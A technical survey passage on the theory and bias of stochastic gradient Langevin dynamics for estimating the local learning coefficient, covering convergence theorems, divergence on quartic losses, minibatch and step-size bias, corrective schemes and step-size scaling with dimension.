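Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, prove a much stronger result for a fixed step size ε, but they make a much stronger assumption, that the curvature of U lies between two positive constants μ and M in every direction and at every point. They also require minibatch gradients to be unbiased, with an error that changes gradually as w changes. If ε is small enough, the chain then has exactly one stationary distribution, and after k steps its distance from that distribution is at most exp(−μεk/4) times the starting distance. The stationary distribution approaches the target as ε goes to zero.

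A degenerate minimum has zero curvature in some directions, but the theorem can still apply because the Gaussian pull adds γ to every curvature. For the loss (u + v)², the curvatures of U are 4nβ + γ and γ, both positive. The same reasoning extends the theorem to all the quadratic examples in the previous section.

It does not extend to valleys that bend. The loss ½(ab − 1)² is again an example, because its minima form the curve ab = 1. At a point where a = b, the curvature of the loss in the direction (1, −1) is 1 − a², which is negative when a is above 1. Under the target distribution, ab varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(nβ), or 0.032 at nβ = 1,000. One standard deviation above 1, the curvature of U in that direction is about γ − 32. With γ = 1, strong convexity fails at points the chain visits often. Raising γ to 100 restores it near the valley floor, but not where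 ab exceeds 1.1.

Even where the theorem applies, the convergence rate it guarantees can be too slow to be useful. If the loss is flat in some direction, μ is at most γ. With the ResNet18 settings from earlier (ε = 2×10⁻⁷ and γ = 1), 3,000 steps lower the bound on the distance by only 0.015%.

### Nonconvex targets

Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, allow any number of minima. In terms of U, their two main assumptions are

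- a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that ‖∇U(w) − ∇U(v)‖ ≤ M‖w − v‖ for all w and v;
- dissipativity, meaning that ⟨w, ∇U(w)⟩ ≥ c‖w‖² − b for some c > 0 and b ≥ 0.

Dissipativity pulls the chain inward, and the Lipschitz condition limits how far it overshoots. The bound on the distance between the chain and its target is the sum of two terms, one that decays exponentially with running time and one that grows in proportion to it. Making the sum small requires a long enough run and then a step small enough for that run. For a fixed step, the bound eventually gets worse as the run gets longer, so it does not show where the chain settles. Part of the growing term comes from minibatch error and does not shrink with the step, so the minibatches must also be made larger.

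The required number of steps also depends on the spectral gap, which sets how fast the influence of the starting point fades in the continuous-time Langevin process. Raginsky and colleagues derive a general estimate in which the inverse of the gap can grow exponentially with nβ + d. For ResNet18, that sum is about 11 million. They call the estimate very conservative and say that a useful bound would have to use the structure of the specific problem. Exponential growth with nβ is unavoidable when there are several local minima, but exponential growth with d may not be. For a smoothed version of the loss, they obtain a bound on the inverse gap that does not depend on d.

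*On the Convergence of Langevin Monte Carlo* describes related results that assume a log-Sobolev inequality for the target instead of relying on the general estimate. Under this assumption, the continuous process converges exponentially fast at a known rate. If the target also satisfies a smoothness condition, the full-gradient algorithm needs a number of steps roughly proportional to d divided by the permitted error. Applying this to a network would require proving the inequality for its localized posterior, with a constant that does not itself make the number of steps exponentially large.

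### The loss of a deep linear network

Hitchcock and Hoogland examined the growth conditions for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by N weight matrices. Each output is a sum of terms that contain one weight from every layer, so it has degree N in the weights. Squaring the prediction error doubles the degree. They prove that L_n is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N. Its gradient therefore has degree 2N − 1, and its second derivatives have degree 2N − 2.

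When N = 1, the model is ordinary linear regression, so the gradient is linear and the curvature is constant. When N = 2, the gradient is cubic, so the Lipschitz condition and the Lyapunov condition of Teh and colleagues both fail. They also fail for every larger N.

Dissipativity survives. Multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the output F by s^N, which implies that ⟨w, ∇F⟩ = N·F. For squared error against a label y, it follows that

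⟨w, ∇‖F − y‖²⟩ = 2N(‖F‖² − ⟨F, y⟩) ≥ −N‖y‖²/2.

The loss can therefore push outward by only a bounded amount, and the Gaussian pull overcomes this at large distances. A deep linear network with this Gaussian pull added has the inward drift that the nonconvex theorem requires, and its only problem is overshoot.

The Lipschitz condition can fail with classification losses too. For a two-layer linear network with output ab and logistic loss log(1 + e^(−ab)), the second derivative of the loss with respect to b is a²/4 at b = 0, which grows without limit as a increases. ReLU networks also violate the condition, because their gradients can jump where a unit switches on or off.

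Hitchcock and Hoogland attribute the rapid growth to degenerate critical points. Rapid growth and degeneracy occur together in deep linear networks, but neither implies the other. The loss w⁴/(1 + w²) has a degenerate minimum with λ = 1/4, but it grows only like w² for large |w|, and its curvature stays between 0 and 2.5. With the Gaussian pull added, it meets every condition on U described so far, including strong convexity. The loss w² + w⁴ has a nondegenerate minimum but violates all the growth conditions. Degeneracy itself therefore doesn't rule out the theorems, which could cover degenerate models without rapid growth.

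### A chain that looks stable and is not

The simplest case of failure is a single weight with U(w) = w⁴/4. The gradient is w³, so a step without noise takes w to

w · (1 − εw²/2).

When w² exceeds 4/ε, the factor in parentheses is below −1, so each step changes the sign of w and increases its magnitude. At ε = 0.0001, the threshold is |w| = 200. Starting from 220, the chain moves to about −312, 1,212, −87,800 and 3.4×10¹⁰, and it overflows 32-bit arithmetic two steps later.

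Samples from the target almost never exceed 3 in size. The injected noise has a standard deviation of √ε = 0.01, so jumping from 0 to 200 in one step would take a draw of 20,000 standard deviations. Escaping through several smaller jumps is more likely, but still so rare that the chain could run for longer than any computer will last without escaping. However, Gaussian noise gives a jump of any size some positive probability, and from anywhere inside the threshold, the chance of escaping for good is at least some fixed positive number. The chain therefore escapes eventually with probability one, so it has no stationary distribution.

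The required jump is 2/ε standard deviations, so this reassurance depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.5 the jump is four standard deviations, and a draw that large occurs about once in 16,000 steps.

Roberts and Tweedie described failures of this kind in 1996 for the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which is SGLD with exact gradients. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, Roberts and Tweedie showed that the algorithm does not converge for certain polynomial log-densities with degenerate critical points. Mattingly, Stuart and Higham proved in 2002 that, for a quartic target and any fixed step size, |w| has a positive probability of growing at least as fast as 2^t forever. The mean of w² therefore goes to infinity as the chain runs.

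Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, studied simulations over a fixed span of time as the steps shrink. For the quartic target, almost every simulated path converges to the exact one, but the averages of |w| and its powers go to infinity. Paths become less likely to explode as the steps shrink, but the explosions grow large enough to dominate the average. LLC estimates are averages of the loss, which is also unbounded, so in principle they could have the same problem.

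Hitchcock and Hoogland summarize this result as showing divergence whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. That overstates the theorem, which concerns one-dimensional equations and requires growth like |w|^p with p above 1. Hutzenthaler and colleagues note that a drift of w·log|w| is too weak for their estimates. A deep linear network with two or more layers is well beyond that borderline case, but extending the conclusion to it requires an argument in many dimensions.

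Their simulations also show that repeated runs can agree closely and still be wrong. For a related equation, in which the noise grows with the state, they estimated a second moment ten times, using 100,000 paths each time. At one noise level the true value was 1.24, but the ten estimates fell between 0.67 and 0.73, all at least 40% too low. At the next noise level, five of the ten simulations overflowed and the other five gave about a third of the true value.

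### What the Gaussian pull can and cannot do

Adding the pull to the quartic example, with w* = 0, changes the factor in the noiseless step to 1 − (ε/2)(w² + γ), so the step increases |w| when w² > 4/ε − γ. At ε = 0.0001 and γ = 100, the threshold for |w| falls from 200 to 199.75. The pull makes the instability slightly worse because it adds to the overshoot. No choice of γ makes a deep linear network satisfy the growth condition, because adding a quadratic term to a polynomial of degree four or more leaves its degree unchanged.

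The pull does help in practice, by keeping the chain out of regions where ordinary steps are unstable. For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the curvature across the valley is a² + b², so the valley gets steeper as a grows. At nβ = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, steps across it become unstable at about a = 6.3. A chain that starts at a = b = 1 could drift there along the valley floor without any increase in loss, and only the pull makes this less likely. The target density at that point is about 5×10⁻⁷ of the density at w* with γ = 1, but about a quarter of it with γ = 0.1. The practical importance of the unstable region in this example therefore depends almost entirely on γ.

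### What a local theorem would have to prove

An LLC estimate concerns one neighbourhood, where the growth problem disappears because any loss with continuous second derivatives has a Lipschitz gradient on a bounded region. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue for a shift from global to local sampling because existing global guarantees rely on assumptions that degenerate losses probably violate. They note that samplers recover useful local information in experiments, and they call explaining this an open theoretical problem.

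A theorem that closed this gap would compare the chain's average over K steps with the average under the target restricted to a neighbourhood B of w*. The proof would have to show that a chain started at w* stays in B for K steps with high probability, and that its distribution within B becomes nearly independent of the starting point in far fewer than K steps. It would also have to bound the errors from step size and minibatches inside B, with constants that remain usable for millions of weights.

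Choosing B is itself hard. If the loss is flat in most of ResNet18's 11 million directions and γ = 1, a typical draw from the target lies about 3,300 units from w*. In a region large enough to hold such draws, the curvature may be far larger in places than it is near w*.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves that the LLC governs how the posterior concentrates in reinforcement learning, but the proof concerns the exact posterior, not the chain used to sample from it. For the chain, Paulin and Whalley cite a 2025 result by Li and Wang that bounds the error uniformly over time. Its assumptions include bounded gradient errors and Lipschitz conditions on every minibatch drift and its derivatives.

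One way to obtain a local theorem is to change the sampler so that it cannot leave the local region. Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, restrict the chain to a bounded set and cancel any step that leaves it or is too long. Restricting the chain would also meet the compactness condition in Watanabe's theorem, which the Gaussian pull does not. Hutzenthaler and colleagues describe an alternative by Milstein and Tretyakov, who obtain convergent averages by discarding simulated paths that leave a sufficiently large sphere. Lau and colleagues similarly removed divergent chains, but chose them by hand instead of fixing a radius in advance.

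Tamed schemes leave the domain unbounded and limit the drift. A common version divides the drift by one plus its own length, so it never moves the chain more than one unit per step. In the quartic example, the ordinary drift from 220 is about −532 and the tamed drift about −1. In one dimension, taming changes almost nothing near the minimum, where drifts are short. With millions of weights, the drift vector can be long even during normal sampling, and taming then adds its own bias. Lamba, Mattingly and Stuart (2007), in *An Adaptive Euler–Maruyama Scheme for SDEs*, adjust the step size during the simulation and prove that this preserves convergence to a stationary distribution. Their scheme stabilizes the discretization but does not address minibatch noise. Neither approach shows that a chain explores a neighbourhood quickly.

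Zhang and colleagues' own theorem comes closer to that question. It bounds the time SGLD takes to reach a chosen set, based on how narrow the bottlenecks are in the rest of the region. This time can be polynomial in d even when exploring the whole space would take exponentially long. In *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Chen, Du and Tong (2019) tightened the analysis and found conditions under which the time to reach a point with nearly zero gradient does not depend on d. They apply their results to matrix factorization, which is closely related to the two-layer linear network. However, both papers bound the time to reach a target, and an LLC chain starts at its target. Estimating the LLC requires an accurate average over the surrounding region, which these bounds do not provide.

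The time needed to leave a basin is more relevant. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that a Langevin process takes at least exp(c·nβ·h) to escape from a basin of depth h, for some constant c. For a barrier of height 0.01, nβh is 46 at the ResNet18 setting and 0.22 at the value of nβ that Hoogland and colleagues used for language models. Even a value of 46 may do little to keep the chain in the basin, because an LLC estimate of 460 at that setting means that the chain's excess loss is typically ten times the barrier height. Results for deep basins at low temperature do not necessarily apply to a chain with this much excess loss.

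Metastability theory offers a more natural formulation because it doesn't require a stationary distribution. The quartic chain quickly settles into a distribution that barely changes until the chain escapes. This is its quasi-stationary distribution, the long-run distribution conditional on not having escaped. If the chain settles much faster than it escapes, one can define λ_chain as the average under this distribution.

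This formulation can also suit the purpose of the LLC better than convergence to the full target. In the earlier u²v⁴ example, the LLC at (0, 1) is 1/2, but a chain guaranteed to converge globally would give 1/4 at very large nβ. Justifying an estimate of 1/2 would require a proof that the chain explores the neighbourhood of its starting point long before it reaches other regions.

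## Bias from finite steps and minibatch gradients

When the loss is quadratic and the steps are not too long, the SGLD chain has a stationary distribution, and one can calculate the sampler bias exactly. In the example below, a direction that should add 0.50 to the LLC estimate adds 0.64 no matter how long the chain runs. Most of that excess comes from minibatch gradients.

### One quadratic direction

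Let w be the distance from w* along one direction, with loss ½μw². The target is a Gaussian with variance 1/a, where a = nβμ + γ. The minibatch estimate of the gradient is aw + ξ, where the error ξ has mean zero and variance s². One SGLD update is then

w_{t+1} = (1 − εa/2) · w_t − (ε/2) · ξ_t + √ε · η_t.

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Once the chain has settled, its variance v is the same before and after a step:

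v = (1 − εa/2)² · v + ε²s²/4 + ε.

Solving for v gives

v = (1/a) · (1 + εs²/4) / (1 − εa/4).

Vollmer and colleagues derived this formula for estimating the mean of Gaussian data. The denominator 1 − εa/4 comes from discretization. It would remain even with exact gradients, because a finite step uses the slope at its starting point for the whole move. The factor 1 + εs²/4 comes from using minibatches. For small ε, discretization adds about ε/4 to the variance whatever the curvature, and minibatch error adds about εs²/(4a).

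Neither part of the bias shifts the mean of w, which is correct at any stable step size, so checking the chain's average position would not reveal the bias. All of the bias appears in the average of w², which the LLC estimate depends on.

Let c be the variance, across training examples, of the gradient along this direction. Averaging over m examples divides this variance by m, and scaling the gradient by nβ multiplies it by (nβ)², so s² = (nβ)²c/m. For example, if μ = 1, nβ = 1,000, γ = 0, m = 100, c = 1 and ε = 0.0001, then a = 1,000 and s² = 10,000. The minibatch factor is then 1.25 and the discretization factor is 1/0.975, so the variance v is 28% too large. The direction contributes ½nβμv = 0.64 to the LLC estimate instead of 0.50.

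Covariances can be affected more. If two losses are both quadratic along this direction and the noise is Gaussian, their covariance is proportional to v², so it is 64% too large. Rescaling a BIF to lie between −1 and 1 removes any factor that all directions share, but s² and a differ between directions, so some distortion remains.

### Which part is larger

The ratio of the minibatch part to the discretization part is s²/a, which equals (nβ/m) · (c/μ) when γ is negligible. For a negative log-likelihood, c equals μ when the model reproduces the data distribution, because both are then the Fisher information along that direction. The ratio is then nβ/m, which is 10 in the example.

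Published values of nβ/m fall on both sides of 1. With the ResNet18 settings of Lau and colleagues, the ratio is about 4,600/2,048, or 2.3. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ = m/log m, which makes the ratio 1/log m, or 0.22 for minibatches of 100. With their settings, discretization is the larger source of bias, unless per-example gradients vary much more than expected from the curvature.

Both parts grow with curvature. The table uses the same nβ, m, ε and γ as the example, with c equal to μ. Every entry in the last two columns should be 0.50.

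| Curvature μ | Contribution with exact gradients | Contribution with minibatches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.514 |
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.641 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 2.33 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 17.0 |

The chain diverges only when εa reaches 4, which happens here at a curvature of 40. Just below that limit the chain stays bounded, but one direction can contribute as much to the estimate as 34 correctly sampled directions. Hessians of trained networks typically have a few isolated large eigenvalues, so a few directions could cause much of the bias. The fact that a chain does not diverge is therefore only weak evidence that its steps are short enough.

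When the bias is small in every direction and γ is negligible, the total error in the LLC estimate is approximately

(ε · nβ/8) · [ tr H + (nβ/m) · tr C ],

where H is the Hessian of the loss, C is the covariance of the per-example gradients, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is proportional to the Hessian trace, and both terms depend on the units of the weights.

### Degenerate directions

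These formulas assume a quadratic loss, which is not the case singular learning theory is about. The squared update from the previous section gives a relation that holds more generally. In a settled chain the average of ‖w‖² no longer changes. With w measured from w*, and angle brackets for averages over the stationary distribution, this means that

⟨w · ∇U⟩ = d + (ε/4) · ( ⟨‖∇U‖²⟩ + ⟨S⟩ ),

where S is the variance of the gradient error summed over all d weights.

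Suppose a model predicts u² for every input and is trained with the squared error ½(u² − y)² on labels y with mean 0 and variance 1. Its excess loss is ½u⁴, so λ = 1/4. With γ = 0, the left side of the relation is four times the LLC estimate. The gradient on one example is 2u(u² − y), and its variance across examples is 4u², so the minibatch error is zero at the minimum.

If we use the earlier values of nβ, m and ε and approximate the averages on the right by their values under the target, the estimate is 0.254, only 1.7% too high. The chain would eventually escape from a quartic loss, so the relation describes its behaviour before then. Here the degenerate direction has much less bias than the quadratic one, but degeneracy doesn't guarantee this, because per-example gradients can cancel on average without being small individually.

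### The general expansion

For smooth observables in general, Vollmer and colleagues prove that the chain's long-run average differs from the target average by a constant times ε, plus terms of order ε². They compare one SGLD step with the exact Langevin process run for a time ε, and show that the observable's expected values under the two differ by terms of order ε². Each unit of time contains 1/ε steps, so these discrepancies accumulate to a bias of order ε.

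In one dimension, the minibatch part of that bias is

(ε/8) · ∫₀^∞ ⟨ s²(w) · u″(w,t) ⟩ dt.

Here u(w,t) is the expected value of the observable after the exact process has run for time t from w, u″ is its second derivative in w, and the brackets denote an average over the target. With a quadratic loss, u″ is 2e^(−at) for the observable w², and the formula gives εs²/(4a), as before. For the observable w, u″ is zero, so the mean was correct.

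Sekkat and Stoltz (2023), in *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics*, write the leading bias as the sum of a discretization term and a minibatch term, both proportional to ε. For n examples and batches of size m, the minibatch term also has a factor of n(n − m)/m when batches are drawn without replacement and n(n − 1)/m when they are drawn with replacement. Setting m = n therefore removes the minibatch bias only when sampling without replacement.

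The proof does not require the minibatch error to be Gaussian, and it covers batches of a single example. To leading order, only the covariance of the error matters. The shape of the error's distribution affects the remainder, which is small only if ε times the batch factor is small.

Sekkat and Stoltz conclude that minibatch error usually exceeds discretization error by orders of magnitude. This is true for an ordinary posterior with β = 1, where the ratio in the quadratic example would be about n/m. It does not necessarily hold for the LLC, because tempering reduces nβ. They also find that the covariance of the gradient error can change substantially over the region a chain explores, so a value of s² measured at w* may not describe the rest of it.

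Both expansions assume growth conditions that deep networks violate, so for a network they only approximate how the chain behaves near w*.

### Rare, large gradient errors

Paulin and Whalley bound the bias of the whole distribution rather than of one average. They use the Wasserstein distance W₂, the smallest root-mean-square distance one can achieve by pairing draws from one distribution with draws from the other. Let a_min and a_max be the bounds on the curvature of U in their strong convexity assumption, σ₂² the average squared length of the gradient error under the target and σ₄⁴ the average fourth power. For small enough ε, in the convention used here,

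√a_min · W₂ ≤ 6ε · a_max · √d + min( εσ₄²/4, √ε · σ₂ ).

The bias is of order ε if the fourth moment is finite. If only the second moment is finite, the guarantee weakens to order √ε, so reducing this part of the bound tenfold requires steps a hundred times smaller. In the one-direction example with Gaussian error, the bound holds but is about eight times too large: it is about 1.03, while the quantity it bounds is 0.13.

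They also prove that the weaker rate cannot be improved if only the variance of the gradient error is known. Their counterexample has a Gaussian target and a gradient error that is usually zero but, with small probability p, equals s/√p or −s/√p with equal chance. Making p smaller makes the nonzero errors rarer and larger but leaves the variance at s². No single bound of order ε holds for every p. For p = 10⁻⁸, they show that the distance shrinks roughly as √ε at larger steps and as ε only at smaller ones.

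Paulin and Whalley note that the stationary variance does not depend on p. For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate depends only on that variance, so its long-run bias is the same with spikes as with Gaussian error and need not be of order √ε.

Rare spikes change how the bias appears in a finite run. If all of s² = 10,000 in the first example comes from spikes with p = 10⁻⁶, each spike has size 100,000 and moves the weight by 5, or about 158 standard deviations of the target. About 3 in 1,000 runs of 3,000 steps contain a spike. The other 997 give 0.51 on average, which contains only the discretization bias, while a spike typically adds about 43. The average over all runs is still 0.64, but almost nobody would see it, and a researcher who discarded the rare run with a spike as divergent would report 0.51.

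Covariances don't have this protection, because the covariance of two quadratic losses depends on the fourth moment of w. In the spike example, the covariance is about 1,700 times too large, compared with 1.64 times for Gaussian error with the same s². Heavy tails can therefore distort BIFs and susceptibilities more than the LLC. In a real network, a jump of 158 standard deviations would also take the chain out of the region where the loss is roughly quadratic, and it might not return.

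*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 result by Simsekli and colleagues that gradient noise in ordinary training closely resembles an α-stable distribution with α below 2. Such a distribution has infinite variance. If it described the gradient error exactly, the average of w² would be infinite even in the quadratic example, and the LLC estimate would never converge because large spikes would keep moving it as the run got longer.

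With a finite dataset, the gradient error at any fixed w is bounded, so its variance is finite. A few examples that most chains rarely draw may still account for most of that variance. Smaller steps also help less when the error has heavy tails. For α = 1.5, the typical displacement it causes shrinks only as ε^(1/3), compared with √ε for Gaussian error.

### Corrections and their costs

The table shows the results of applying several corrections in the first example, where the correct contribution is 0.50 and plain SGLD gives 0.64. All values are for chains that have fully settled, with Gaussian gradient error.

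| Correction | Contribution | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steps ten times smaller | 0.514 | Ten times as many steps to cover the same simulated time |
| Minibatches ten times larger | 0.526 | Ten times as many gradients per step |
| Modified SGLD | 0.521 | Gradient variances at every step |
| Extrapolation from ε and ε/2 | 0.498 | A second run and more random error |
| Lattice discretization | about 0.53 | Some bias from clipping |

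For the same number of gradients, smaller steps do better than larger minibatches here because they reduce both parts of the bias. However, larger minibatches are easier to process in parallel and may take less time. Control variates can also lower s² by using stored gradients from a reference point to reduce gradient noise.

Vollmer and colleagues' modified SGLD injects less noise to offset the minibatch noise. In one direction, it replaces √ε · η with √ε · (1 − εs²/8) · η. This reduces the injected variance by about ε²s²/4, the amount that minibatch error adds. The factor 1 + εs²/4 in the stationary variance becomes 1 + ε²s⁴/64, and the discretization part does not change.

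The formula in their introduction subtracts four times as much as it should, because it uses the covariance of the full gradient where the later derivation uses that of half the gradient. In the example, this would make the variance 49% too small. Even the correct version makes the bias worse once εs² exceeds 16. In a test with 1,000 data points, it did worse than plain SGLD when large steps were used with batches of 10, but better with batches of 200 at every step size shown.

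The correction requires the covariance of the gradient error at the chain's current position. For ResNet18, the full matrix would have more than 10¹⁴ entries, so in practice one would have to use the diagonal or another approximation. Standard software returns the gradient summed over a minibatch, so estimating even the diagonal takes extra computation. Sekkat and Stoltz point out that repeating this at every step may cancel the savings from using minibatches. Vollmer and colleagues show that a noisy but unbiased estimate of the covariance still removes the leading minibatch bias, although it changes the higher-order terms.

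Adaptive Langevin dynamics, the method that Sekkat and Stoltz favour, avoids estimating the covariance. It gives the chain a velocity and a friction that changes during the run. Gradient noise makes the velocities too large, and the friction rises until they have the right variance. This removes the leading minibatch bias if the noise covariance is the same everywhere. Otherwise, the remaining bias is proportional to how much the covariance varies around its average. Sekkat and Stoltz reduce it further by letting the friction depend on position. The method needs additional variables and settings, and a full friction matrix would be as impractical for a network as a full covariance matrix.

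**Richardson–Romberg extrapolation** uses two runs to cancel the leading term of the bias, provided the bias is a constant times ε plus smaller terms. It doubles the estimate at ε/2 and subtracts the estimate at ε. In the example, the estimate is 0.641 at ε and 0.570 at ε/2, so the corrected estimate is 2 × 0.570 − 0.641, or about 0.50. Unlike modified SGLD, this method corrects both parts of the bias and needs no information about the gradient noise.

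Extrapolation increases random error. If both runs have the same number of steps, the one with smaller steps covers half as much simulated time, so its estimate has about twice the variance. If the runs are also independent, the extrapolated estimate has about nine times the variance of the original, or three times the standard error. Giving the second run twice as many steps lowers this to about 2.2 times the standard error, but the two runs together then take three times as many steps as the original run. Using the same injected noise in both runs could reduce the error further if it makes their estimates rise and fall together.

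Extrapolation also requires both chains to have settled. If both start at w* and run for only 29 steps, the expected value of nβ times the excess loss is 0.61 at ε and 0.44 at ε/2. The second value is lower because that chain has had less simulated time to spread out. Extrapolating from the two gives 0.27, which is further from the correct value of 0.50 than either.

A third step size partly tests whether the bias is proportional to ε. If it is, each halving of ε should change the estimate by about half as much as the previous halving did. The settled values in the example, 0.641, 0.570 and 0.535, fit that pattern. A researcher can also extrapolate over minibatch size, since the minibatch part of the bias is proportional to 1/m for a quadratic loss when the dataset is much larger than the minibatch. Doubling the estimate at m = 200 and subtracting the one at m = 100 gives an estimate of 0.513,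 which still has the discretization bias but not the minibatch bias.

**Lattice discretization.** Mensch and colleagues change the form of the step. Every weight moves by exactly +√ε or −√ε, and the gradient only affects the probability of each direction. If ĝ is the minibatch gradient for one weight, the probability of moving up is

½ − (√ε/4) · ĝ.

The average move is −(ε/2)ĝ, as in SGLD, but the squared move is always ε, so gradient noise cannot increase it. For a single quadratic weight, the stationary variance is exactly 1/a, with no bias from finite steps or minibatch gradients, as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

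In the example, they stay there only if |ĝ| is at most 200, and about 6% of minibatch gradients exceed that. Mensch and colleagues clip such gradients, which weakens the pull toward the centre and makes the variance about 6% too large. They acknowledge that clipping can introduce a bias but report no serious problem in their tests.

A greater limitation for neural networks is that the lattice method controls the noise in each weight separately. Mensch and colleagues show that minibatch noise still affects the covariance between the moves of different weights. For the loss (u + v)², every example pushes u and v equally, so their gradient errors are identical, and the method removes only half of the minibatch bias along u + v. If k weights share a direction equally, it removes 1/k of the bias. It may therefore remove little of the bias along a sharp direction of the loss that is spread over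 thousands of weights.

Their tests use the KL divergence between Gaussian fits to measure how far the sampled distribution is from the correct one. On a linear regression with 20 parameters and minibatches of 8, the divergence at the larger of two step sizes was 19.9 for SGLD and 6.1 for the lattice method. With minibatches of 64, it was 0.84 for SGLD and 0.17 for the lattice method. The step sizes shrank during these runs, whereas LLC estimates use a fixed step.

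Mensch and colleagues describe the lattice method as consistently better than SGLD on a logistic regression with 31 parameters, but their results are mixed. At the largest step size, with minibatches of one or two examples, SGLD failed while the lattice method remained stable. At the middle step size, SGLD was more accurate for every minibatch size from 8 to 64, and it achieved the lowest divergence in the comparison.

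In a one-dimensional test with α-stable gradient noise (α = 1.5), SGLD quickly failed as the noise grew. The lattice method and SGLD with clipped gradients both stayed stable, and the lattice method stayed closer to the target. The lattice method's main advantage for networks may therefore be that it limits the effect of extreme gradients, but clipping gives SGLD much of the same protection with a smaller change to the algorithm.

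### A trend that comes from the sampler

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* leaves open how large the fixed-step bias is. The formulas above give its size for quadratic losses and some guidance for simple degenerate losses. For a deep network, the size is still unknown because it depends on curvatures and gradient noise throughout the region that the chain explores.

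The bias changes during training because s² does, so it can distort comparisons between checkpoints from one run, where a constant bias would do little harm. For squared error, the gradient on each training example is the prediction error multiplied by the derivative of the prediction, so gradients shrink as the network fits its training data. If c falls from 1 to 0.1 in the first example while the curvature stays at 1, the contribution falls from 0.64 to 0.53. With a thousand such directions, the LLC estimate would fall from 641 to 526 even though λ stayed at 500.

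The same mechanism can raise the LLC estimate if per-example gradients become more varied. It can also distort comparisons between networks. Two networks with identical loss surfaces but different amounts of label noise can have different gradient variances, and SGLD would then give them different LLC estimates.

A trend in the reinforcement-learning study might have this cause. The study trained agents to reach a goal in a grid and found mean LLC estimates of 28, 126 and 329 in three successive phases of training. Within the last phase, the estimate gradually declined in every run, although the policy hardly changed. The study interprets this decline as training moving toward simpler representations of the same policy, but did not test whether sampler bias could explain it.

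Under plain SGLD, their settings would make a large minibatch bias unlikely. With nβ = 1,000, batches of 4,800 episodes and a step size of 10⁻⁶, the minibatch part is about 0.005% of a direction's contribution when c = 1, and would reach 10% only if c were near 2,000. But they used a variant of SGLD that adapts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. As gradients shrink during training, the effective steps can grow, so the bias could change in either direction. The twelvefold rise across phases is much harder to explain by a change in bias than the slow decline within the last phase.

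Researchers could test such trends by measuring the gradient variance at each checkpoint and repeating the LLC estimates with steps half as long. A trend that comes from fixed-step bias should shrink by about half, provided the chain still has time to settle. Reusing one random seed at every checkpoint would not reveal the problem, because the bias would still change with s².

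## How the step size must shrink with model and dataset size

The bias formulas so far all assume a fixed network and dataset. If a network gains directions like those it already has, the bias stays the same fraction of the LLC estimate, so ε doesn't need to change. But when nβ grows with n, more data requires smaller steps, and the usual rule doesn't shrink them enough.

### The d^(−1/3) rule

The best-known result on step size and dimension concerns the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes each move by taking one Langevin step with the exact gradient. It accepts the move with a probability chosen to make the target distribution exactly stationary, and otherwise stays where it is. Longer steps explore faster, but MALA rejects more of them.

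Roberts and Rosenthal (1995), in *Optimal scaling of discrete approximations to Langevin diffusions*, studied product targets, in which all d weights are independent and have the same distribution. They found that the best step size ε, which is the variance of the injected noise, is proportional to d^(−1/3). As d grows, the best acceptance rate approaches 0.574, whatever distribution the weights share. The chain then needs on the order of d^(1/3) steps to explore the target, compared with d for a random-walk sampler that doesn't use gradients. Efficiency stays fairly high for acceptance rates between about 0.4 and 0.8, so the step size doesn't need precise tuning.

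Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*, work through a Gaussian target, which shows where the exponent comes from. If U has curvature a in every direction, their expression for the acceptance ratio of a move from w to w′ simplifies to

log ratio = (εa/4) · [ U(w) − U(w′) ].

Once the chain has settled, the log ratio has a mean of −(εa)³d/32 and a standard deviation of about √((εa)³d)/4. Both depend on d only through (εa)³d, so ε must shrink in proportion to d^(−1/3) to keep the acceptance rate fixed. The best value of εa is about 2.7 · d^(−1/3), which is 0.012 for ResNet18's 11 million weights.

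The proof assumes independent weights, a very smooth density and a chain that has already reached its stationary distribution. Independence is not always necessary, because Breyer, Piccioni and Scarlatti (2004), in *Optimal Scaling of MALA for Nonlinear Regression*, obtained the same power for a class of nonlinear regression models.

The third assumption matters more for LLC estimates, because their chains start at w*. If w* is the minimum of U, the log ratio for the first move is about −(εa)²d/8. With εa = 0.012 and 11 million weights, that is about −200, so MALA would essentially never leave w*. Fearnhead and colleagues describe a 2005 analysis in which Christensen and colleagues found that a chain started near the mode needs ε proportional to d^(−1/2).

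### Why the rule does not transfer to SGLD

SGLD accepts every move, so it has no acceptance rate to tune. When the step is too long, MALA rejects more moves, whereas SGLD accepts them and its samples become more biased. Adding MALA's accept-reject test to SGLD would mean evaluating the loss on the full dataset at every step, which would defeat the purpose of using minibatches.

Choosing the step size to minimize the correlation between successive draws doesn't work either. Fearnhead and colleagues point out that longer steps can reduce this correlation in SGLD while increasing the bias. They suggest choosing the step size with the kernel Stein discrepancy, a score that compares the draws with the gradient of the target.

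That score can fail in the opposite direction. *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (Negrea, Yang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a matrix factorization experiment whose chains started at the posterior mode. The smallest possible step size, 10⁻¹⁰, scored best, and the chains hardly moved. An LLC chain tuned this way would give an estimate near zero.

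### Two measures of the same bias

The effect of dimension on SGLD's bias depends on how one measures the bias. If d directions have equal curvature a and the gradients are exact, the chain's variance in each direction is 1/(1 − εa/4) times the correct value, by the single-direction formula from the previous section.

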